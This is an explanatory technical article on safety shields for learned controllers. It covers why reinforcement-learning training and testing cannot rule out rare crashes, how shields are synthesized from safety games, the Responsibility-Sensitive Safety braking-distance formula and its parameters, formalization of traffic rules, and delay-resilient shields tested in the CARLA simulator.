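# Safety Shields for Self-Driving Cars, Robots and Aircraft: Formally Derived Braking and Landing Controllers

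## What a safety shield does

A safety shield is a small program that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each command the controller issues, passes safe commands through unchanged, and replaces unsafe ones, usually with an order to brake, stop or land. In aerospace, this is called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists road vehicles, walking robots, robot arms, spacecraft and fighter jets among the machines engineers have applied it to.

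A shield is similar to an ordinary safety cut-out, but its designers derive it from an exact statement of what must never happen and a mathematical description of how the machine and its surroundings can move. Unlike training and testing, this produces a proof of safety, though the proof holds only under certain conditions.

### Why training and testing are not enough

Developers might train a neural network to drive a car by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The developers add reward for progress and subtract it for crashes. After training, the car might brake in time in almost every run.

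A controller trained by reinforcement learning can still cause rare crashes because training maximizes the average reward, which a rare crash barely lowers. Suppose braking late gains 1 point each time but causes a crash once in 10,000 times. With a crash penalty of 1,000 points, the average loss is only 0.1 points, so braking late still increases the average reward. A penalty of 100,000 points raises the average loss to 10 points, which outweighs the gain, but the network can learn this only if the car crashes often enough in training. Even then, the network is an approximation and can be wrong in situations it rarely encountered.

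Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, tested penalties for safety violations on five simulated systems, including a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. They set the penalty at 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, repeated each training ten times and evaluated each result on 1,000 runs. With larger penalties, the unshielded controllers committed fewer violations but did not stop committing them. The controllers that scored best on the task itself had low penalties and also broke the safety rule.

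Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues got much the same result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), where a simulated car learned to drive round a block. Each crash into a wall brought a penalty and a restart. The car's score rose over about 150 rounds of training, but it was still crashing at the end. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, the car learned faster and never crashed. These are toy simulations, and a larger network trained for longer would probably crash less. But this kind of training doesn't guarantee zero crashes, and *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) still describes learned controllers without safeguards as open to "occasional catastrophic failures".

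Very low failure rates take too long to demonstrate by testing alone. If a controller crashes with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A million clean runs therefore show, with 99% confidence, only that p is below about 4.6 in a million. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation uses a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence through flying alone would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

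Tests also tend to miss faults that arise between parts. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with a planner that drew the path, a safety system that slowed the car sharply when it strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast it could turn the wheels at low speed. On a tight turn into traffic, facing a concrete barrier, the car could not steer quickly enough to stay on its path. The safety system slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. Each part was sensible on its own, and the fault appeared only under particular conditions.

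### From a rule to a refusal

A shield leaves the network, called the *main controller*, unchanged. The main controller is capable but unproven, and it can be as complicated as its makers like. The *specification* states exactly what must never happen, in a form a computer can check, such as "the distance to the wall never reaches zero". The *model* describes mathematically how the machine and its surroundings can move, for instance how hard the brakes can slow the car. Together, the specification and model determine the *safe region* (also called the winning region or invariant set), which is the set of states from which the machine can avoid the forbidden event whatever the surroundings do within the model. The shield is designed to keep the machine inside this region. When the shield refuses a command, an action or controller called the *fallback* takes over.

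The safe region excludes states in which nothing bad has happened yet but a failure can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time. A car at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop, so it is in the safe region only if its distance d from the wall satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. If its maximum deceleration is 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles per hour must start braking at least 125 metres from the wall.

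Suppose a car with the same brakes is driving towards the wall at 30 metres per second, and the shield checks its commands ten times a second. Stopping from that speed takes 56.25 metres. At 60 metres from the wall, the main controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The shield calculates from the model that a tenth of a second later the car would be 56.99 metres from the wall and moving at 30.2 metres per second, a speed from which stopping takes 57.00 metres. The car would be about a centimetre short of the distance it needs, so the shield rejects the command. It would have accepted a command to hold the speed, which would have left 57 metres with 56.25 needed. One step later, holding the speed again would leave only 54 metres, so the shield would brake.

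An action is unsafe if it leads to a state from which harm may no longer be avoidable, however far ahead the harm lies. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall. Their numerical example is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once open, must stay open for three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres does no immediate harm, and perhaps none at all if enough water drains away meanwhile. But in the worst case 6 litres flow in before the valve can close, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

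The worst case includes what others might do. Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield for car following that makes a stationary car reverse if the car in front is close or is reversing at high speed. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that treating improbable events like likely ones may be too cautious. Some shields instead allow a small, stated risk.

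Inside the safe region, at least one safe action always exists, and the fallback can be any safe action. A gust or fault that the model left out can push the machine outside this region, where no action is guaranteed to be safe. Designers still have to decide in advance what the machine should do there. According to Könighofer and colleagues, they usually choose either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Cars and hovering drones can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its equivalent fallback is to circle in a safe place, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

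### Pre-shields and post-shields

A *pre-shield* gives the main controller a list of safe actions at every step, and the controller picks one. A *post-shield* checks the action the controller has chosen and overwrites it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call the two "preemptive" and "post-posed" in the longer 2017 version of their paper.

A pre-shield needs a controller that can take a list of safe actions as input. Several standard learning algorithms have versions that can. The network then chooses from the list, using what it has learned about which actions best serve the task. A post-shield requires no changes to the controller, so it can guard one that is already trained. Its corrections are cruder because any safe replacement satisfies the specification, even one that is bad for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the controller rank several actions,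 so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

A post-shield also complicates rewards during training. If the network chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the reward comes from an action the network didn't choose. One option is to penalize the refused action, which discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that the network stops making them. The other is to give the refused action the reward that the replacement earned, but then the network may never stop making unsafe choices, because the shield always overrides them. Under both schemes, the shield has to stay on after training.

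A controller performs better when the shield is active during training than when engineers add it afterwards. The comparison by Brorholt and colleagues calls these approaches "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding", though the two terms are also used for a different distinction. In car following, the controller that trained with the shield reached a cost of 6,912, against 11,371 for the one that got it later (lower is better). The second controller had learned a strategy that the shield then kept interrupting.

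### Where the idea came from

Könighofer and colleagues place shields within supervisory control, a theory that Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987, in which a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the controllers below it. Shields also draw on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, so the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second (Crenshaw, 2008). The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight control program for normal use and a secondary one that engineers adapted from the older 747.

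In a Simplex design, someone has to devise the trusted controller and the rule for switching to it, whereas shield synthesis computes the protective component automatically. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for hardware circuits, with a traffic light as the example. The light's controller may depend on sensor readings, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and become too complex to verify. But only a few rules are critical: the highway and the farm road never have green together, both show red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must show red before green passes from one road to the other. The shield enforces these rules whatever the main controller does and otherwise leaves its output unchanged. Certifiers then need to examine only the shield, or the procedure that generated it.

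Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2018. The same year, Fulton and Platzer published a related idea that uses a theorem prover instead of automatic synthesis. In a November 2025 survey in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, but note that shields were first used in robotics and autonomous driving only in recent years. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command, so the user never has to write or read the model. The tool needs a simulator whose rules a program can read. A public road has no rules that can be read this way, so building the model is still the hard part there.

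### Emergency braking and proofs about networks

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), the conventional system in many cars, also overrides the driver. It brakes when the estimated time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, becomes too short. Suppose the car in the earlier wall example uses a fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds, chosen only for illustration. At 30 metres per second, it brakes 45 metres from the wall, which is 11 metres too late, and hits the wall at about 13 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, it brakes at 15 metres, although it needs only 6.25 metres to stop. The rule is still useful, since braking removes 80% of the crash energy in the faster case. But the threshold was not derived from a model of what the car can do, so there is no proof that it prevents a collision. Replacing it with a threshold that provably keeps the car in the safe region would turn the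 rule into a shield.

Hand-written rules have the advantage that people can read them. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the decisions of automatically computed shields are often as hard to interpret as those of the networks they guard.

Proving that the neural network itself never issues an unsafe command is more ambitious than using a shield to stop such commands from reaching the machine. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable work on such proofs, but judge that the complexity of these networks often rules out rigorous guarantees. A proof about one network also does not automatically apply after the network is retrained, while the argument for a shield still holds because it does not depend on the network. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that run-time assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, not to justify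 using a main controller that nobody has any confidence in.

### The conditions on every guarantee

Every shield guarantees that the forbidden event will not occur if the machine starts in the safe region, the machine and its surroundings move only in ways the model allows, and the sensors report the state correctly. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that, in general, provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system.

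The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues includes this condition. They compute the shield by solving a game between the controller and its environment, and they count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. Their theorem therefore guarantees that the specification holds until the environment departs from the model, but does not cover what happens afterwards.

Some shields offer a weaker guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible states into small cells and simulate a limited number of starting points in each, so their calculation may miss a movement that the model permits. They therefore claim only statistical safety. For car following, they have 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. This evidence again comes from testing, though the controller being tested is much better.

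The condition on the sensors is easy to overlook because it appears in the proof only as the assumption that the state is known. As Könighofer and colleagues observe, a shield can keep a car out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Suppose the car in the earlier example is 40 metres from the wall and a faulty sensor reports 60. The shield will approve a command to hold the speed even though the car is already too close to stop.

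## Writing a braking rule

The wall in the earlier example stood still, so only the car's own stopping distance mattered. A car in front keeps rolling while it brakes, which leaves more room, but it can brake without warning, and the car behind needs time to react. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving, turns "do not hit the car in front" into a minimum gap that accounts for the front car's braking distance and the rear car's reaction time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars whose driving decisions come from remote computers.

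### Deriving the distance

A crash lies in the future, and a shield needs a condition it can check now. RSS uses the current gap and the current speeds. The gap must be larger than the RSS distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max), or zero if that is negative.

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
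- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- b_min is the deceleration the rear car will at least reach once it brakes.
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

The rear car is the *ego vehicle*, the one the shield controls. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates at a for another ρ seconds before it brakes. In that time it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. Braking from that speed at b_min takes another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) metres. The front car covers v_f²/(2·b_max) metres before it stops, and the formula subtracts this because the ego vehicle can use that stretch of road too. If the result is negative, any gap is enough, as when a car at 10 metres per second follows one at 30.

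The formula compares only where the two cars stop. To rule out a collision before then, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b_min is smaller than b_max. Under this assumption, once the cars reach equal speeds, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

This argument fails if the ego vehicle has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that the cars can then collide while braking, even though the ego vehicle's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. Ignoring the response time, they need 56.25 and 50 metres to stop, so the formula accepts a gap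 of 7 metres. But the gap would have to shrink by 12.5 metres before the speeds matched, so the ego vehicle would hit the front car after about 0.8 seconds. Koopman and colleagues added a second distance for this case and require the larger of the two.

RSS pairs the safe distance with a *proper response*, which specifies what the car must do when the gap becomes too small. The ego vehicle may accelerate for up to ρ seconds at no more than a, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this fits the Simplex architecture. The distance check determines when the shield overrules the main controller, and the proper response is the fallback.

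Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera X that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. Their proof still assumes that b_min is below b_max, so it doesn't cover the case that Koopman and colleagues found. They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that with any shorter gap, some behaviour within the model ends in a crash. A shorter safe gap would therefore require different assumptions.

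### The parameters decide how the car drives

In this illustrative example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle covers 31.5 metres before it brakes and 136.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 56.25 metres while braking, so the RSS distance is 111.4 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

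| Assumption | RSS distance | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 111.4 m | 3.7 |
| Response time halved to 0.5 s | 83.2 m | 2.8 |
| b_min raised to 6 m/s² | 66.0 m | 2.2 |
| b_max raised to 10 m/s² | 122.6 m | 4.1 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 167.6 m | 5.6 |
| Wet road, both braking values halved | 191.3 m | 6.4 |

Every row uses the same formula, yet one car would drive at a normal distance and another would leave room for a dozen cars. Small delays also add a lot of distance. With the starting values, an extra tenth of a second adds 5.8 metres, although the car travels little more than 3 metres in that time. The rest comes from assuming that the car speeds up during the delay and then has to brake from a higher speed.

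Even the meaning of b_min can vary. Hasuo defines it as the hardest *comfortable* braking of the rear car, while Koopman and colleagues define it as the least braking the car is *capable* of. A car that brakes comfortably at 4 metres per second squared might manage 7 on a dry road, so using the second definition would cut the gap from 111 metres to 53. Two teams could both implement the formula correctly, and one team's car would keep about twice the gap of the other's.

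### Where the numbers come from

The ego vehicle has no way to determine how hard the car in front can brake, so the rule has to assume a maximum, b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing it, since a high value covers more real cars but makes the ego vehicle drive very cautiously. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for human and automated drivers and for wet, icy or snowy roads.

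IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, is the closest thing to an official answer so far. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it sets a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users, including vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, can reasonably be expected to move in common driving scenarios. Developers still have to put numbers on these assumptions. IEEE (2024) published a separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find and validate them, but cautions that complying with IEEE 3321 does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

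Some researchers take the numbers from recorded traffic. Hasuo cites a study of everyday driving for ρ = 0.3 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, which gives a gap of 69.9 metres at 30 metres per second. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, uses a highway response time of 0.8 seconds, which would increase the gap to 93.2 metres with the other values unchanged. *SafeCast* estimates the acceleration and braking limits from driving data because they vary with the weather, the vehicle and the driver. This makes the gaps more realistic on average, but b_max should reflect the hardest braking possible, and emergency stops are rare in ordinary traffic, so a limit estimated from recordings is probably too low.

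Brake tests are better evidence about the ego vehicle, and legal braking requirements give a rough lower limit for b_min. But both apply to a car in known condition on a known surface. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, list many reasons the real value can be lower, including hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope, or a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. The surface can also differ between the two cars. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. b_max has no firm upper limit either, because owners can fit better tyres and brakes.

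Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared), the distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, it is 727 metres. A single worst-case value for all roads is therefore impractical. They propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, such as "flat, dry divided highway", and proving a safe distance for each. The car then has to work out which region it is in, and it can get this wrong. The proof doesn't cover that uncertainty, but engineers can estimate it separately.

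### Dense traffic

Human drivers keep much smaller gaps than most in the table. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that drivers at 30 metres per second commonly follow at much less than 45 metres.

Suppose the ego vehicle with the starting values follows a car at slightly more than 111.4 metres, and another car, also at 30 metres per second, moves into the gap 50 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle restores a safe gap by braking at 4 metres per second squared, it must brake for about 1.7 seconds, slowing to 23.4 metres per second (84 kilometres per hour). To return to its old speed, it must open up a gap of 111.4 metres again, and another driver can then move into that gap. On a busy road this could repeat indefinitely, and every car behind would have to slow down too.

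Koopman and colleagues warn that such a car may be safe but "quite annoying on the road". It may also create danger if drivers behind it brake sharply or overtake impatiently. Lower values of b_max and ρ would reduce the gap, but lowering them without better evidence only makes the proof apply less often. A more promising option is an extension of RSS, mentioned by Hasuo, that permits swerving as well as braking, so a smaller gap is enough when there is space to the side.

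### Side gaps, junctions and hidden people

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built RSS from five common-sense rules, one of which is to keep a distance from the car in front. Under the other four, a car must not cut in recklessly, must rely on right of way only when others give it, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

RSS applies the same braking calculation to side gaps. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then slow their drift to a stop, and it adds a small margin because no car drives perfectly straight. Suppose each car might accelerate sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared and can slow its drift at 0.8 metres per second squared, the response time is 1 second, and the margin is 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight then need 35 centimetres between them. If one is already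 moving towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need more than 2.2 metres. Strauss and Mitsch left the proof of the sideways rule for future work because a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first, so their argument for the forward direction doesn't easily extend to it.

A situation counts as dangerous only when the forward gap and the side gap are both too small. The required response depends on which gap became too small last. Two cars driving side by side have no forward gap, so if one starts to cut in, the side gap becomes too small last. The car cutting in must then stop moving sideways, while the other can carry on. If the cars are in the same lane, the forward gap becomes too small last, and the rear car must brake. The parameters therefore also determine which lane changes count as reckless. With the starting values, the driver who moved in 50 metres ahead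 broke the rule, although many people would consider that a normal lane change.

At a junction, a car on the main road may keep going as long as the car on the side road can still stop before entering. But a driver with priority must brake to avoid a collision if there is enough distance to stop. This applies, for example, when another car has run a red light and is stuck in the intersection, or when a pedestrian steps into the road against a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

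Hidden road users are harder to handle because a car that planned for the worst case would often be unable to move. A building at a corner could always hide a car going fast enough to hit anyone who pulls out, so a driver who allowed for every possible speed could never join the main road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the ego vehicle assume a speed limit for whatever it cannot see. They likewise let it assume that a child behind a parked car won't suddenly run out, which is a strong assumption to make about children. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as hiding a child would bring traffic to a halt, but they would vary the caution with the circumstances. The car could drive faster in the middle of the night, slow down when children are nearby, and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street.

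The car in front can also hide a stationary car. If the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid it, the ego vehicle may be unable to stop, even though it kept the RSS distance. RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is false, a crash can occur for which nobody is clearly responsible, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede.

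### Proper conduct instead of a promise

A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot escape if the cars in front, behind and on both sides all close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash unless it stays in the parking lot. They therefore formalized the "duty of care" from tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Their model, RSS, defines what each road user must do, and its central theorem is that no collisions happen if everyone follows these rules.

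Not everyone will follow the rules, however. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents the guarantee as a car that never initiates a dangerous situation and so never causes an accident, and predicts that such cars would be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human drivers. This prediction covers only accidents for which the car is to blame, and its passengers could still be injured by someone else's reckless driving. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring the ego vehicle to compensate for other people's mistakes. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, the car should even cross lane markings to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. But the rule applies only when such a manoeuvre is available, and the car plans it assuming that the other driver will continue as before.

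Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that RSS ignores crashes the ego vehicle causes between other cars. A driver who repeatedly brakes for no reason could cause a rear-end collision two cars back without ever touching another car. RSS doesn't forbid this because it checks the ego vehicle against each other car separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this design deliberately. Each neighbouring car limits the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. If the ego vehicle also had to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. The objection stands even though the cars behind would not collide if they kept their own RSS distances, because real drivers often don't keep them. A separate rule against needless braking would help without invalidating the proof.

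The assumptions also determine who is blamed for a crash. In RSS, once the gap is too small, the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If b_max were 8 metres per second squared, a driver who braked at 9 to avoid hitting a child, and was then hit from behind, would be the one who had broken the rules. A low b_max lets a manufacturer's cars follow more closely and also reduces the manufacturer's blame, which is a good reason to let regulators choose it.

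### Putting the rules into logic

Each driving scenario needs its own rule and its own proof, and Hasuo notes that there are a huge number of scenarios. One response is a program logic called dFHL, which extends a classic method for proving programs correct to continuous motion. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) writes statements in this logic as {A} α {B} : S, meaning that if condition A holds at the start, manoeuvre α finishes with B true and keeps S true throughout. For car following, A is the safe gap, α is the proper response, B is that the car has stopped, and S is that there is no collision. When the end condition of one manoeuvre is the start condition of the next, the two proofs can be joined. Researchers used this to derive a rule for pulling over, which requires the car to reach a particular place without crashing. *Formal Verification of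 Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic to Simplex designs that return control to the main controller once condition A holds again with some margin.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated the wording of the rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. They left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding crashes because they found them too vague. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do define both mathematically, but only with further assumptions, such as the speed of a hidden car. Even "do not hit someone from behind" had two readings. If it means the car must ensure there is no collision, the obligation lapses once a collision is inevitable. If it means the car must not deliberately cause one, the obligation still holds then but is trivially satisfied.

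The rule that right of way is given, not taken, caused more trouble. Read literally, it is satisfied if nobody gives way and all traffic stands still, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added that somebody must receive right of way. Their first formula for the rest of the rule required every car either to wait or to have right of way from everyone else. A car sliding through a junction on a wet road cannot wait, so the formula obliged it to make all the others give way. They replaced that formula with a rule that a car without right of way does not proceed.

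Actual traffic law raises similar problems. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They translated the rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and evaluated them on a public dataset of recorded traffic. Linear temporal logic cannot express time limits, such as a requirement that a car restore its gap within three seconds. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses language models to help translate the rules, therefore uses metric temporal logic, whose operators can include them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formalized rules side by side to find those that conflict.

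A precise definition can still be the wrong one. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which uses the RSS distance to decide when a traffic scenario is dangerous, compares its definition of a cut-in with two earlier ones. The broader of the earlier two includes any lane change that ends in front of the ego vehicle, and researchers using it counted 7,219 cut-ins. The other also requires the car to keep moving sideways throughout and to be within a maximum distance, and researchers using it counted 1,017. A rule against reckless cut-ins would apply to very different sets of manoeuvres depending on which definition it used.

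## Computing a braking shield automatically

People worked out the RSS distance with algebra, whereas shield synthesis uses a search. Designers list the possible states of the car and its surroundings, the moves each can make, and the states that count as a crash. A program then works out which actions are safe in each state.

### The safety game

The program treats driving as a game between two players. The car picks an action, such as braking, and the surroundings pick a reply, such as another car speeding up. The surroundings win if play ever reaches a crash state. A car that can always avoid a crash against an opponent trying to cause one will also be safe among real drivers, as long as they only make moves that the model includes.

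The algorithm works backwards from the crashes:

1. Mark every crash state.
2. Mark every state in which each of the car's actions has at least one possible reply that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new marks.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions for which no reply leads to a marked state.

The algorithm always stops because there are finitely many states and it never removes a mark. The unmarked states form the safe region. Each of them has at least one allowed action, since step 2 would otherwise have marked it. The safe region is the largest set W of non-crash states such that, for every state s in W, some action a keeps every possible next state s′ in W.

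The shield blocks only the actions it must. If it allowed any of them, the surroundings could then bring about a marked state, from which they could force a crash.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. Its state consists of the number of free cells ahead, d, and its speed in cells per step, v. In each step, the car changes v by at most 1 and then moves v cells. It crashes if fewer than v cells are free.

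Braking always leaves the car slower and further from the wall than coasting or accelerating would, so if braking fails, the other two fail too. A car at speed 4 that brakes moves 3 cells, so the first pass marks distances 0, 1 and 2. Braking from distance 3 or 4 leaves the car at speed 3 with 0 or 1 cells free. The first pass marked both of those states, so the second pass marks distances 3 and 4. The table gives the distances each pass marks if the top speed is 4.

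| Speed | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Shortest safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth pass adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The last column agrees with a direct calculation. A car that brakes at every step moves (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 cells before it stops, so it can stop if d is at least v(v−1)/2.

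Suppose a car is at distance 9 with speed 3. If it accelerates, it moves 4 cells and has 5 left, but at speed 4 it needs 6 to stop. If it braked from then on, it would move 3 cells, then 2, and reach the wall at speed 2. The shield therefore blocks accelerating. If the car coasts, it moves 3 cells and has 6 left, and at speed 3 it needs only 3 to stop, so the shield allows coasting. It also allows braking.

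The wall makes no moves, so this version has no real opponent. Suppose instead that the road is slippery, and the car may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. Stopping from speed 3 can now take 5 cells instead of 3. On a dry road, a car at distance 8 and speed 3 may coast, because it will have 5 cells left. On the slippery road it might have only 4 left, so the shield allows only braking, however unlikely a slide is, because this model has no probabilities.

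### Two cars at a crossing

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues used this method in the driving simulator CARLA in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). They describe their work as the first use of shields in a realistic driving simulator. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), gives a fuller account.

In the first scenario, two cars approach a crossing with no lights or signs. The ego vehicle's main controller is CARLA's standard driver, which the researchers made more reckless. The shield has to prevent a collision no matter how the other car brakes or accelerates.

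The model records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres, up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, up to 20. This gives 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations for one car and about 1.15 million for two. Every half second, each car accelerates, coasts or brakes.

CARLA's cars move continuously, so the researchers made the model pessimistic by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. The modelled car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 100 metres to stop from its top speed. It would need 25 metres if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, as in the earlier wall example.

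The definition of a collision is cruder. A state is unsafe if both cars are equally far from the crossing. This includes two cars on different roads, each 60 metres from the crossing, but excludes one car in the middle of the crossing with the other 2 metres away. The algorithm takes the definition as given, so its proof cannot reveal a mistake there.

### Acting on old information

Sensing, processing and transmission take time, so a shield's information about its surroundings is always slightly out of date. A known delay matters only when the surroundings could have behaved in more than one way since the last observation. Suppose the car on the slippery road receives its observations one step late. The latest one put it at distance 12 and speed 3, and it has coasted since, so it now has either 9 or 8 free cells. Coasting again is safe from 9 but not from 8, so the shield has to make it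 brake. On the dry road, the same delay would make no difference, because the wall doesn't move and the shield can calculate the car's exact position from its recorded actions.

A *delay-resilient shield* therefore stores the last observed state and every action the car has taken since. It allows an action only if that action is safe in every state the car might now be in. Sometimes no action is safe in all of them. For example, if the other car may or may not have passed the crossing, the only safe action might be accelerating in one case and braking in the other. The algorithm then marks this situation as unsafe and works backwards from it, so that the car never gets into it.

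Each combination of an observed state and a sequence of remembered actions counts as a separate state. With three actions and a delay of three steps, there are 27 sequences, which would turn 1.15 million states into about 31 million. Cano Córdoba and colleagues reduce this number with a method that Chen and colleagues developed, which solves the game for no delay, then for one step, then for two, and so on. If the car cannot guarantee safety from a state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard that state before increasing the delay. The table shows how long the synthesis took on a desktop computer.

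| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

The computer synthesizes the shield once, before the car drives, so a few minutes is acceptable. The bigger problem is that each step of delay after the first multiplies the synthesis time by about 3.5. If the shield checked four times a second instead of twice, a 1.5-second delay would be six steps, and at the same growth rate the two-car synthesis would take about two hours.

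The shield prevented a collision in every simulated scenario, with various starting positions and speeds. With no delay, the car braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it began to brake earlier, and the shield switched on and off several times in one approach. It switched on to guard against the most dangerous thing the other car could do, then switched off when observations showed that the other car had done something less dangerous.

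Cano Córdoba measured how much this caution reduces performance in a simpler simulation, in which a robot collects treasures on a grid while a child chases it. With a pre-shield, the robot collected an average of 50.1 treasures in 2,000 steps with no delay, but 30.2 with a delay of three steps. The robot collected fewer treasures with post-shields, but they intervened less often.

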